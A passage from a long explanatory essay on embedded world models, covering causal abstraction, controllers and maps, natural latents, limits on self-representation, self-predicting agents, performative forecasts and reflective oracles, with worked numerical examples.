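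*Causal Abstraction Toy Model* works out which questions can be answered from such a summary. A medical sensor takes several noisy measurements of a physiological value X, averages them, and displays the result Y with a little extra error. If the average replaces the measurements in the model, interventions on X and Y work as before, and an intervention on the average corresponds to setting all the measurements at once, in any of the ways that produce that average. Questions about probabilities are harder because the average, though it contains everything in the measurements that affects the display, may leave out information about X. If the sensor occasionally gives wild readings, for instance, a doctor who could see the separate measurements would discount those, which she can't do from the average alone. Wentworth therefore keeps the average together with a sufficient statistic for X.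 Probabilities that involve X, Y and this richer summary are then correct, even if the sensor is part of a much larger model. A change to a single measurement still has no clear counterpart in the abstract model.

A thermometer makes its readout match the air, whereas a thermostat makes the air match its dial. In the terms of *Cartographic Processes*, the thermostat's dial setting is the territory and the room is the map. Any control process looks like a cartographic process if one treats the controller's target as the territory and the environment as the map. In both devices, a complicated mechanism makes the system behave as if there were a single causal arrow from territory to map.

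This duality led Wentworth to informally conjecture that every match between a causal map and a causal territory comes from *coarse-graining*, a cartographic process inside the territory, or some combination of the two. This is because either the arrows already line up or something like a controller makes the system behave as if they did. Coarse-graining merges many nodes into one. For example, the molecules of air in a room mostly gain and lose energy through the same walls and neighbors, so they can share one node with a temperature.

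Two circuits from Geiger and colleagues suggest that the conjecture needs at least one more ingredient. In the first circuit, B₁ records whether inputs A₁ and A₂ are equal, B₂ records whether A₃ and A₄ are equal, and the output C records whether B₁ and B₂ agree. In the second, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and C copies it, while D₁ records whether A₁ and A₂ are equal but has no effect on C. Each circuit has seven variables, and a one-to-one relabeling turns the values of one into the values of the other. B₁ and D₁ always have the same value in normal operation, but only B₁ is a cause of C. The relabeling merges no nodes, and neither circuit contains a controller. The circuits match only if a complicated change to several mechanisms in the second is treated as simply setting one variable in the first.

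Wentworth noticed a similar gap in a conjecture by Beckers and Halpern, who had proposed that in any sufficiently strong abstraction, each high-level variable comes from its own separate group of low-level variables. In a comment on *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, his review of their paper, he offered a counterexample in which a random permutation scrambles some variables and the high-level model has them in their original order. Every unscrambled variable then depends on the same permutation, so the low-level variables can't be divided into separate groups. He was fairly sure of the example but asked readers to look for flaws. Both cases change how a system is described, and the informal conjecture holds only if such redescriptions count as coarse-graining or if some rule excludes them.

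### A forecast that seems to follow the rain

The *Abstraction 2020* post subtitled "Here Be Monsters" describes four systems whose abstract causal structure differs from their physical causal structure because they contain embedded maps or controllers.

In the first, some background variables B determine almost everything about X, and a map M estimates X from B. For example, B might be yesterday's pressure chart, X whether it rains today, and M a forecast. The arrows run B → X and B → M, with none between X and M. But if the forecast is good enough, the system looks as though the forecast were based on the rain itself, with an arrow X → M.

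An example with illustrative numbers, which are not Wentworth's, shows how far the abstract arrow can be trusted. Let B be a fair bit, let X copy B with a 1 percent chance of error, and let M copy B exactly. M and X agree 99 percent of the time. The abstract graph, B → X → M, reproduces that agreement with a 1 percent chance of error on the second arrow.

| Question | Actual graph | Abstract graph |
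|---|---|---|
| Chance of M = 1 after observing X = 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance of X = 1 after do(M = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of M = 1 after do(B = 1) | 1 | 0.98 |
| Chance of M = 1 after do(X = 1) | 0.5 | 0.99 |

The first two answers match, and the third is close. The last is badly wrong, because making it rain doesn't change yesterday's pressure chart and so doesn't change the forecast. As the error in X shrinks toward zero, the two graphs become impossible to tell apart by observation, while the mistake about do(X = 1) grows toward its maximum of one half.

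Wentworth repairs this by changing what the abstract intervention means. Setting X in the abstract graph now corresponds to setting both X and M in the actual one, so do(X = 1) becomes do(X = 1, M = 1). (To reproduce the 0.99 exactly, one would have to set M to 1 only 99 percent of the time.) The abstract prediction is then right, but only because the experimenter has set the forecast to the predicted value, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether rain affects forecasts. It also requires access to the modeler. If M is a person's belief, the experimenter has to change that belief along with the weather.

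Combining interventions adds a further requirement. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, call a high-level model an *exact transformation* of a low-level one if some mapping from low-level to high-level interventions meets three conditions. The mapping must reach every high-level intervention, corresponding interventions must give the same probabilities on both levels, and the mapping must preserve order. If one low-level intervention keeps all of another's settings and adds more, its high-level counterpart must keep all the settings of the other's counterpart.

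Suppose X copies B without error, so the repaired intervention gives exactly the right probabilities. The actual do(X = 1, M = 1) must then correspond to the abstract do(X = 1), and the actual do(M = 1) can correspond only to the abstract do(M = 1). The actual do(X = 1, M = 1) extends the actual do(M = 1) by also setting X, but the abstract do(X = 1) doesn't extend the abstract do(M = 1), because it doesn't set M. The mapping therefore fails to preserve the order of interventions. Someone who has fixed the forecast at "dry" can't then make it rain, because the repaired way of making it rain resets the forecast. The repair satisfies the definition only if the permitted interventions exclude changes to the forecast alone. Setting B would avoid the conflict in this error-free case, since it moves X and M together, but it wouldn't change the rain independently of the forecast.

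This kind of mistake can happen without any modeler. Rubenstein and colleagues describe how researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and got contradictory results from trials of different diets. Some diets raised one type of cholesterol and some raised another, and the two types have opposite effects on the heart, so "raise total cholesterol" described two different interventions. Xia and Bareinboim point out that most definitions of causal abstraction exclude such cases by assumption, and they propose a more general definition that allows them. "Make it rain" is ambiguous in the same way, since it may or may not include changing the forecast. Distinguishing the two types of cholesterol can remove the ambiguity in the diet trials, but removing it in the rain example requires knowing where the modeler is and what it reads.

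### Controllers and a thermostat

The second case adds a variable Y that the map controls. Take a street lamp on a timer. The date and time, B, determine whether it is dark outside, X. The timer's estimate of when the sun sets, M, controls the lamp, Y. A passer-by would think that darkness turns on the lamp, and her model X → Y would be right every evening. But during a solar eclipse, the lamp stays off despite the darkness. As before, Wentworth can keep the abstract arrow by defining "make it dark" to include changing the timer.

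He connects maps with controllers partly through a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby, which, according to its title, shows that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that the original proof covers only some regulators, and they prove a different version. They take the joint states of a regulator and its environment and mark some as good. The regulator succeeds if there is a non-empty set R of good joint states that the system never leaves once it is inside. An observer can then attribute to each regulator state x the belief that the environment is in one of the states y for which (x, y) is in R. Because the system never leaves R, these beliefs remain consistent as new input arrives.

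The theorem applies to every good regulator, but the model it attributes to one can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer always attributes the same belief to it. When a detective eliminates suspects one by one, the observer attributes beliefs that change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues accept both results and stress that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the regulator. Their theorem therefore supports only a weak form of the idea that controllers contain maps, because it doesn't show that a controller's map is detailed or useful.

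The third case is a thermostat. The abstract model has a single arrow from the dial to the room temperature. In the physical system, the heater and the temperature affect each other, and a graph without cycles can show this loop only by giving each variable a separate node at each moment. No arrow in that larger graph corresponds to the abstract one. The abstract model still correctly predicts that turning the dial changes the temperature in the long run, that holding the temperature fixed by other means doesn't move the dial, and that dial settings and temperatures are correlated if nobody interferes.

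The abstract arrow works because the controller cancels other influences. Suppose a room loses heat in proportion to the difference between the inside and outside temperatures, and the dial is at 20 °C. When it is 0 °C outside, the heater has to supply twice as much heat as when it is 10 °C, but the room settles at 20 °C both times. In a record of settled readings, the room's temperature seems unrelated to the weather or the heater, although both affect it. The abstract model fails when the controller does, for example if someone opens all the windows in January and the heater can't keep up.

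In *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, Blom and Mooij (2021) study systems of this kind, in which a variable responds to a lasting disturbance but later returns to its original value. They prove that a graph can correctly represent which variables are independent at equilibrium without representing the effects of interventions. Algorithms that infer causes from patterns of independence may then draw arrows in the wrong direction. Blom and Mooij suggest that this could explain some of the disagreements between such algorithms' output and the networks biologists have drawn for signaling proteins. A modeler that learns by watching a well-controlled system could make the same mistakes.

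### A node that notices interventions

Wentworth's last case is a node that reacts when someone intervenes on the graph. For example, a room at 20 °C might have ten thermometers, each accurate to about a tenth of a degree, and a warning light that comes on when one disagrees sharply with the rest. If someone sets one reading to 25 °C, the light comes on. If someone heats the room to 25 °C, all ten readings rise together and the light stays off, as it does if someone sets all ten readings to 25 °C.

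The detector works only because its design reflects how the readings normally arise, from one shared temperature and independent errors. Wentworth describes it as an incomplete embedded map of the graph's structure. It is also fairly crude, because a broken thermometer and an intervention can produce exactly the same readings, so the light indicates only that the usual structure has failed somewhere. Even so, it undermines the convenient assumption that one can use an intervention to ask about the graph from outside, without any node responding to the fact that someone intervened. An abstract model that leaves out the light may still predict the other variables correctly, but it will miss anything that depends on the light.

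### What the modeler remembers

None of these cases uses natural latents, which came later. One can see how a physical modeler would affect natural latents by adding its memory to the observables. The following example is again an illustration and doesn't come from Wentworth and Lorell.

Let Λ, N₁ and N₂ be independent fair bits, and let the two observables be X₁ = (Λ, N₁) and X₂ = (Λ, N₂). For example, Λ might be the season, which leaves traces in two towns, and N₁ and N₂ might be whether it hailed in each town. Either observable determines Λ, and the two are independent given Λ, so Λ is an exact natural latent. Now let a modeler's memory M be a third observable.

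If the modeler remembers only the season, then M = Λ. The season can still be worked out from any one of the three observables. Given Λ, M is fixed and therefore independent of X₁ and X₂, so mediation still holds and Λ is natural over all three.

If the modeler also remembers the hail in the first town, then M = (Λ, N₁). Redundancy still holds, but mediation fails. Given Λ, the observables X₁, X₂ and M each have one bit of entropy, for a sum of three bits. Their joint entropy given Λ is only two bits, because X₁ and M both contain N₁. The mediation error is the difference, one bit.

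A lemma by Wentworth and Lorell gives the same number as an upper bound. If a variable Y has at most ε bits of uncertainty once X is known, then attaching Y to X as an extra child node, in any graph that includes X, adds at most ε to that graph's error. In the example, attaching M to Λ adds at most H(M | Λ), which is zero for the first memory and one bit for the second. The bound can be larger than the actual error. If the modeler remembers the hail correctly only 90 percent of the time, H(M | Λ) is still one bit, but the actual error is about 0.53 bits.

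No other latent works in the second case. X₁ and X₂ have only Λ in common, so an exactly redundant latent can't contain N₁ and can't account for what X₁ shares with M. The two towns and this modeler therefore have no natural latent, although the two towns alone have one.

Treating the modeler as part of the first town makes Λ natural again, with the pair (X₁, M) and X₂ as the observables. This requires knowing what the modeler remembers, and it fails if the modeler has visited both towns. If M = (Λ, N₁, N₂), the mediation error over the three observables is two bits, and grouping M with either town still leaves one bit that M shares with the other. A modeler with detailed memories from many places connects parts of the world that would otherwise be independent given the latent. Leaving the memory out of the observables, as the theorems about Alice and Bob do, also avoids the problem, but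 it again excludes the modeler from the modeled world.

### The graph as described from outside

Wentworth's early work put modelers inside the graph. It defines an embedded model and a cartographic process, and gives cases in which a modeler's presence changes the answer to a causal question. By the standard used for the four senses, it treats physical inclusion only partially, because its general conclusion is an informal conjecture. The later theorem on natural latents is rigorous, but it applies to the traveler's memory in the same way as to Carol's notebook, so it only permits the modeler's inclusion.

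Both approaches also start from a finished description of the graph. Whoever repairs the intervention on the rain already knows that a forecast exists and depends on the pressure chart. The designer of the warning light knew how the ten readings arise. In the memory example, someone chose to count the two towns and the modeler as three observables before the calculation began.

The forecast in the first case is in a much worse position because its record, which agrees with the rain on 99 days out of 100, could also come from an instrument that read the rain directly with an occasional error. A forecaster could test whether the forecast depends on the rain or the pressure by making it rain on a day when the pressure chart indicates dry weather and seeing whether the forecast changes. But the M in Wentworth's graph can't do this, because no arrow leads from M to anything else.

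## A model that must include its own modeler

A forecaster who plans an experiment has to predict what she will see after each action she might take, so her model must include her own actions. Her brain produces those actions and also holds the model, so to explain them fully, the model would have to describe her brain, and therefore itself. It doesn't have enough room to do this in full detail. The circularity is fairly harmless, although it looks like the worse problem.

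### How much of itself a modeler can record

A modeler with n bits of state can be in 2ⁿ states. If it is part of a world of n + m bits, and every combination of bits is possible, the world has 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ states, or 2ᵐ for each state of the modeler. With n = 3 and m = 2, for example, the modeler has 8 states and the world has 32, so the modeler can't represent each state of the world with a different state of its own.

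Adding memory could close the gap for a modeler outside the world, but not for one inside it, because k new bits of memory also enlarge the world by k bits and leave the modeler still m bits short. The modeler inside could turn existing matter into memory, which shrinks m, but m reaches zero only when nothing is left except the modeler. The proviso about combinations also matters, because if the rest of the world always copied the modeler's own bits, the modeler's state would determine everything.

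The same counting argument applies within the modeler. A self-model that takes up r of the modeler's n bits can't distinguish all 2ⁿ of the modeler's states unless the other bits depend entirely on those r. This is one reason the cartographer can't draw every detail of her office on a map that lies in the office. None of this counts against abstraction, because the goal in natural abstraction theory is to find summaries with far fewer possible values than the systems they summarize, and a modeler's summary of itself might also be small.

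Counting bits doesn't settle the matter for continuous quantities, since the decimal digits of one real number can encode two others. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, reaches a similar conclusion for classical and quantum systems, whether deterministic or random. He shows that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains him. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the theorem using a map from the state of the whole system to the state of the observer. If two states of the whole give the observer the same state, he can't tell them apart from inside, and at least one such pair exists in any nontrivial case. The 2008 paper disputes what Breuer inferred from this about quantum measurement. The theorem still allows an observer to distinguish a great many states, such as a hot room from a cold one.

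Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, argues that the difficulty comes from the act of observing. An observer perfectly observes a yes-or-no property if he can get into a state that yields the right answer whatever state the observed system is in. With an outside system, he can get into a different state for each property he wants to check. He can't do this as freely when he observes himself, because his state is part of what he is observing. For example, he can't check whether he is in a dreamless sleep, because he would have to be awake to check. Aerts uses a diagonal argument to prove that every observer has some definite properties that he can't perfectly observe.

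Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, makes the most general argument. Let u be a complete history of the universe. An *inference device* is a pair of functions of u. The setup X(u) covers how someone has configured the device and which question it is to answer, and the conclusion Y(u) is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Both are functions of u because the device is part of the universe. The device *weakly infers* a quantity Γ(u) if for every possible value γ there is a setup x such that, in every history with X(u) = x,

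Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

For example, a weather computer weakly infers tomorrow's weather if someone can set it to a question about each kind of weather, such as "Will it rain?" or "Will it snow?", and its answer to each question is right in every history in which it has that setting.

Every device fails for at least one quantity. One such quantity is Γ = −Y, the opposite of the device's own conclusion. When the question is whether Γ equals 1, the correct answer is yes exactly when Y = −1, which is when the device answers no, so its answer is wrong under every setup.

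This argument uses no physics. It applies to devices that observe or remember as well as to those that predict, and it holds even if the device has unlimited computing power or someone has stored the correct answer in its program. It also doesn't require anyone to react to the answer, as drivers react to a traffic forecast. Wolpert attributes the result to the device being part of the universe it draws conclusions about.

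However, Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity there is some device that infers it, so a second device could answer the question that the first cannot. He points out that the limit may not matter for the particular questions people often want answered. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) extends the approach to sets of devices, such as a community of scientists, and derives limits on what they can jointly know.

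In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) use a generic model of physical interactions to prove severe restrictions on self-observation, self-representation and self-control. They argue that adding a supervisory component with more power to observe, represent or control the rest of the system doesn't get around these restrictions.

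These theorems rule out a complete or infallible self-model, but they allow one that is partial and sometimes mistaken. Natural abstraction theory deals only with partial models, so the theorems are no objection to it. They also don't specify what a good partial self-model would contain.

### Self-reference without paradox

It is easy to write a program that prints its own source code. This line of Python does it:

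`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The program's first half stores a template with a gap in it, marked %r. The second half fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. Because the program uses the same template twice, it doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. This doesn't conflict with the counting argument, because the source code is one fixed text, whereas a complete record of the world would have to change whenever the world did. The program prints its source but not the contents of the computer's memory while it runs.

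A data structure can refer to itself even more easily. Suppose the cartographer's map is a computer file with an entry for her office, and the entry for "the map on the desk" is the address of that same file. Anyone who follows the address arrives back at the same map, as many times as they like, so a finite file can represent endlessly nested maps. Looking up the color of the desk on the map on the map on the map is as easy as looking up the color of the first desk. The address solves the storage problem, but some computations would still never finish, such as listing every desk on every nested map.

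Wentworth took a similar view in a 2020 comment exchange under a post about goal-directed behavior. The post's author had asked what one could throw out of a perfect model of the world to get a simpler model that doesn't refer to itself. Wentworth replied that simplifying the model can instead introduce self-reference. He described the physical world as one large causal graph in which nothing refers to itself. Compressing that graph to fit into a head that is itself part of the graph sometimes produces a simpler model that does refer to itself.

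The author objected that a perfect model inside the world is different from the world. Wentworth replied that because he is part of the world, his model of it has to contain a model of him, and therefore a copy of itself. He proposed writing this model like a self-printing program and expanding only the parts a given question requires, since he is too small to expand all of it. On this view, the hard problem is finding out which questions such a model can answer, and how quickly. He suspected, from the way game theory works, that it could answer a whole class of optimization questions efficiently, but he didn't know how to set them up so that the algorithm would be correct and always halt. The author agreed that he had confused the cost of expanding a self-referential model with the difficulty of defining one.

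Another commenter doubted that the copy was necessary, because a modeler could leave itself in the model as a black box. Wentworth answered that he would still need to know which outputs follow from which inputs. He also didn't want to rule out modeling any part of the world in advance. If he saw a scan of his own brain, he should be able to learn something from it. This is a good reason to want a self-model that can grow with the evidence, but it doesn't show that a modeler always needs a copy of its whole model. A single number works well for the astronomer who corrects for her slow reactions.

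### Clouds and strange loops

In two posts of *Abstraction 2020*, Wentworth worked out how to draw self-reference in a causal graph. He describes an agent-like system as one that has a model of how the results B depend on its actions A and uses that model to choose an action. He writes this as (A → B) → A, a function that takes a model and returns an action.

In Wentworth's diagrams, a cloud around part of a graph stands for the model of that part, meaning the rules that relate its variables. An arrow from the cloud to a node means the node's value depends on those rules. If the node is itself inside the cloud, Wentworth calls the result a *strange loop*. The graph still has no cycle, because an action in such a loop depends on a model of its consequences, not on the consequences themselves, which come later.

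Wentworth's example is an agent that can invest up to one dollar and is paid twice what it invests. The agent invests the full dollar and comes out a dollar ahead. A variable that isn't an agent could also have the value $1, and nobody could tell the two apart by watching ordinary rounds of investment. But if someone fixes the payout at $2 regardless of the investment, the variable stays at $1, while the agent no longer has a reason to invest and so invests nothing. For Wentworth, agents and non-agents differ only in such predictions about interventions.

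A commenter asked why the notation doesn't distinguish the true model from what the agent believes the model to be. Wentworth replied that the two are the same for the idealized agents of game theory, because the rules and everyone's strategies are common knowledge. In a physical system they are separate, and he treats a mismatch between them as a failure of the abstraction. This is a large concession, because a human investor will go on investing her dollar if someone secretly fixes the payout. The strange loop gives the right prediction only if the intervention changes her beliefs along with the payout, just as the repaired way of making it rain had to change the forecast.

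An ordinary causal graph contains no clouds, and adding arrows cannot create one. Wentworth hoped that some ordinary graphs would still abstract into graphs with clouds. This requires certain questions about the ordinary graph to have the same answers as questions about changing the model inside the cloud. The warning light that compares ten thermometers meets this condition because it comes on when an intervention breaks the usual structure. But Wentworth acknowledges that this example has no arrow from the cloud back into itself, so it has a cloud but no strange loop.

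An investor who learns by trial comes closer, though this example isn't Wentworth's. She invests nothing in the first round and $1 in the second, remembers both payouts, and in the third round repeats whichever choice left her better off.

| Payout | Gain in round 1, investing $0 | Gain in round 2, investing $1 | Investment in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the investment | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Fixed at $2 in every round | $2 | $1 | $0 |
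| Fixed at $2 in round 3 only | $0 | $1 | $1 |

Every arrow runs forward in time, from investments to payouts to memory to the third investment. If we merge the rounds into a single A and a single B, her final choice looks like a strange loop, because she stops investing once the payout no longer depends on her investment. This abstraction works for a lasting change in the payout but fails for a sudden one that hasn't reached her memory. Her self-model records only what happened when she invested different amounts, not how she decides.

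### What an evolved agent would know about itself

Another 2020 post in the sequence approaches self-models through evolution. Animals have to breathe, eat and move, and a new environment may change what they eat without changing how they breathe. Simulated evolution produces modular organisms when demands vary independently like this. Real organisms are modular too. For example, changing specific genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. Wentworth expected that someone could eventually prove a theorem to the effect that, in a world of nearly independent parts, evolution tends to produce world models with the same divisions.

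But one of those parts may itself be an evolved agent that models the world. Wentworth closed the post by asking what such an agent's model of itself would look like, and said he didn't have much to say about it yet. He thought an answer would be very useful because it would provide a standard, testable on real organisms, for theories of how embedded agents should model the world and make decisions. He also hoped it would help answer Garrabrant's question of whether everything that behaves like an agent must be built like one.

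The later theory of natural latents suggests a partial answer. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a Markov chain whose state has two components. Over T steps, one component almost certainly stays the same, while the other changes until it is nearly independent of its starting value. The initial state and the state T steps later then give the same estimate of the conserved component (redundancy), and the two states are nearly independent given that component (mediation). Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect the conserved component to be an approximate natural latent between the two states.

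They don't apply this to a modeler, so the following example is not theirs, and its numbers are only illustrative. The chain consists of the cartographer's internal states, one for each hour, with each state reduced to two independent bits. The first bit records whether she tends to underestimate slopes, and has a 0.1 percent chance of flipping each hour. The second records whether she is thinking about rivers, and has a 30 percent chance of flipping each hour. Each bit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1. The latent is her initial tendency about slopes.

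| Hours between the two states | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.011 |
| 10 | less than 0.001 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | less than 0.001 | 0.987 |

The mediation error is the information about rivers that carries over, and the redundancy error is the uncertainty that remains about her initial tendency when only the later state is known. After one hour, the tendency doesn't account for everything the two states share. After ten hours, it accounts for nearly all of what they share, and she almost certainly still has the tendency. After 1,000 hours, the tendency has become nearly unpredictable, so the latent is useful only on intermediate timescales.

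The conserved component is an attractive candidate for the self-model because it can be much smaller than the modeler, which satisfies the counting argument. It would also explain how the cartographer and a colleague who makes the same predictions about her can agree about her character, since their natural latents would approximately match.

The latent mainly omits what she is thinking right now. It works only because passing thoughts have faded by the time of the later state. Once she has decided to move to the coast, and the decision lasts, it is part of the conserved component. While she is still deciding, it isn't, because her earlier states don't contain the outcome. Yet this is when an embedded agent most needs a model of itself, as in the choice between the $5 and $10 bills. Comparing states one second apart would capture the thought, but nearly everything else in her head also carries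 over from one second to the next, so the latent would need to hold almost as much information as her full state.

It also doesn't require a self-model. A stone's crystal structure stays the same while its surface warms and cools, so the structure is a natural latent between the stone's early and late states, even though the stone has no model of itself. The cartographer may likewise have a lasting tendency to underestimate slopes without ever having noticed it. The mathematics shows that this tendency would be worth representing, but not whether she represents it.

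Finally, a modeler's internal states alone usually don't form a Markov chain. Suppose she writes down a thought about rivers, forgets it, and reads the note ten hours later. In the two-bit example, a perfect note that restores the old thought raises the mediation error from almost zero to one bit. Counting the notebook as part of her would restore the Markov property, but the theorem doesn't justify doing so. By the standard used for the four senses, natural latents permit self-modeling without handling it. Clouds and strange loops do concern a modeler that appears in its own model, and they yield predictions about that modeler, but Wentworth didn't show how to get a strange loop from an ordinary graph.

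### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* models agents as Bayesian learners that predict their own future actions as well as their observations, so they have to resolve uncertainty about themselves as part of the universe. Self-prediction matters most when other agents run similar algorithms, because what an agent learns about itself is then evidence about them.

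A standard game illustrates why. Two agents with the same program each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that considers its own action unrelated to the other's always expects to do better by defecting. But if it is unsure of its own action and 90 percent confident that the two actions will match, whichever it takes, cooperating has an expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points and defecting has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. These numbers are illustrative, but the framework does lead to forms of cooperation that classical, decoupled agents can't achieve. Its idealized agents can also form consistent predictions of one another, including unlimited levels of predictions about predictions.

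So this work includes the upcoming choice that the conserved component leaves out. But its agents are far more capable than any physical modeler because, like AIXI, they weigh every computable hypothesis, which no computer can do exactly. The framework is also about prediction, whereas Wentworth asked about concepts, specifically which summary of itself a limited agent would use.

*Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) comes closer to that question. It distinguishes the summaries an observer makes of a system from those the system makes for itself, which it calls *internal coarse-graining*. For example, a cell's signaling network may contain an astronomical number of possible molecular species, but its reaction rules respond only to certain fragments of them. Those fragments mark the finest differences that affect the cell. The summary variables then constrain what the molecules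 do next. Horibe and Suzuki call this downward causation, in a weak sense that involves no new forces. Their self-referential loop runs from molecules to summary to later molecules, so a graph with separate nodes for each moment needs no cycle.

This would separate the cartographer from the stone, provided that she has a variable for her tendency and it affects what she does, for instance by making her measure slopes twice. It wouldn't settle which odds the coin-counting machine's count stands for, even though the count affects the machine's later states. Horibe and Suzuki also concede that observers have to discover a system's own variables, and the information measures they suggest for this describe statistical relationships, which are not the variables themselves. Their account is a conceptual framework and has no counterpart to the theorem that two natural latents are equivalent.

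It does include a simple form of self-prediction. The summary variables yield a predicted next state, and Horibe and Suzuki call the difference between this prediction and the system's actual next state the *internal gap*. A large gap triggers a correction. For example, bacteria normally swim toward sugars and amino acids, but reverse course when the concentration becomes high enough to upset their internal balance.

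Their best example for Wentworth's question is again *E. coli*. When the temperature rises, the bacterium suppresses its genes for respiration before the oxygen runs out. If the usual relation between warmth and oxygen reverses, the population can evolve a weaker link between temperature and gene suppression. In a very simple evolved agent, a self-model may amount to a regulatory link that prepares the agent for a state it will soon be in. The link doesn't represent the preparation itself, and a bacterium probably doesn't need it to.

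## When the modeler changes what it summarizes

A forecast that people read can cause or prevent the event it describes, whereas *E. coli*'s preparations for a lack of oxygen don't cause the lack. In Wentworth's example, drivers see a route with little traffic on Google's traffic map of New York, take it, and fill it with cars. An official in the transportation department could deliberately make the map as inaccurate as possible by checking it regularly and closing roads. Wentworth considers this kind of territory, which reacts to the map and makes it wrong, the biggest barrier to a theory of embedded world models.

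He proposes that such a map should randomize its recommendations over several routes instead of sending everybody on one. It would then end up at a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

Suppose 1,000 people are driving to the same place. The highway takes 10 minutes and the coast road takes 20, plus one minute for every 50 cars on the road. If the map sends everyone to the highway, the trip takes 30 minutes, and the empty coast road would have taken 20. If it sends everyone to the coast road, the trip takes 40 minutes, and the highway would have taken 10. But if it sends each driver to the highway with probability 3/4, about 750 cars go that way and both routes take about 25 minutes. No driver gains by switching, and a map that shows 25 minutes for each route is accurate.

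Randomizing is less effective against the official. If he had to choose which of the two roads to close before the map randomly selected one to recommend, randomizing could keep the recommended road open half the time. But Wentworth's official checks the map first, so he can close the recommended road every time. Wentworth also acknowledged that he hadn't defined the rules of this game, including what the map is meant to maximize.

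### Forecasts that survive their own announcement

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p that a road will jam, and f(p) is the actual probability of a jam once people have heard the announcement. The announcement is accurate if

p = f(p),

which makes p a *fixed point* of f. If drivers avoid the road in proportion to the warning, so that f(p) = 1 − p, the only fixed point is 0.5. Announcing 0.9 lowers the actual probability to 0.1, and announcing 0.1 raises it to 0.9.

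*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that forecasts can influence outcomes and still be accurate. For a single event, let f(p) be its probability once a forecast of p is published, and suppose f is continuous. Then f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, so it equals zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is accurate.

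The argument fails if f jumps. For example, if the official blocks the road whenever the announced probability of a jam is below 0.5 and keeps it clear otherwise, then f(p) is 1 for p below 0.5 and 0 for all other p, so no announcement is accurate.

A forecaster can partly get around the jump by flipping a fair coin each day to choose between announcing 0.5 and 0.4999. The road then jams on about half the days, which matches the average forecast. Perdomo makes the same point with a smaller jump and proves that a randomized rule of this kind exists however outcomes respond to the forecast. His method starts with forecasting algorithms that can handle an opponent who, like the official, sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The forecaster runs such an algorithm for n rounds, keeps the n rules it used, and then picks one at random for each new forecast. With suitable algorithms, the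 remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

This result depends on how closely someone checks the forecasts. Rounded to two decimal places, the forecast is 0.50 every day, and the road jams half the time, so the forecasts look accurate. But the road jams exactly when the forecast is 0.4999, so anyone who reads all four decimals can predict every jam. Perdomo's example passes every check that varies continuously with the forecast, but it would fail a check that separates two almost identical forecasts.

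### Oracles that answer at random

The same difficulty arises when programs try to predict each other. If each one simulates the other, both run forever. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, get around this with an imaginary device, an *oracle*, that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A question consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a probability p. The oracle's answer O(M, p) must satisfy two conditions:

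- if P(M outputs 1) > p, the answer is always 1;
- if P(M outputs 1) < p, the answer is always 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. An oracle that meets these conditions for every question is *reflective*, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one exists.

Now let the official be a program that asks the oracle whether the probability of a jam is above 0.5, then blocks the road if the answer is 0 and clears it if the answer is 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the road jams with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, but then the road would never jam. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, and the road would always jam. The only consistent value is q = 0.5. When the probability of a jam is exactly 0.5, the oracle can answer at random, so the official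 can block the road with any probability between 0 and 1, which fills in the jump in its response.

The official still does the opposite of every answer he gets, so anyone who overheard the answer could predict perfectly whether the road will jam. The answers count as correct only because they concern the probability of a jam before the oracle answers. This is the same compromise as in the forecast of 0.5 or 0.4999.

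Fallenstein and colleagues also use the oracle to make decisions. To choose between actions 0 and 1, an agent describes a coin whose probability of heads is

[u(1) − u(0) + 1] / 2,

where u(0) and u(1) are the expected utilities of the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. This probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether it is above one half and acts on the answer. If action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, for example, the utilities might be 1 and 0.75. The coin then lands heads with probability 0.375, the oracle answers 0, and the agent takes the $20. When several such agents interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. None of them needs a list of the other players, who are ordinary parts of the environment.

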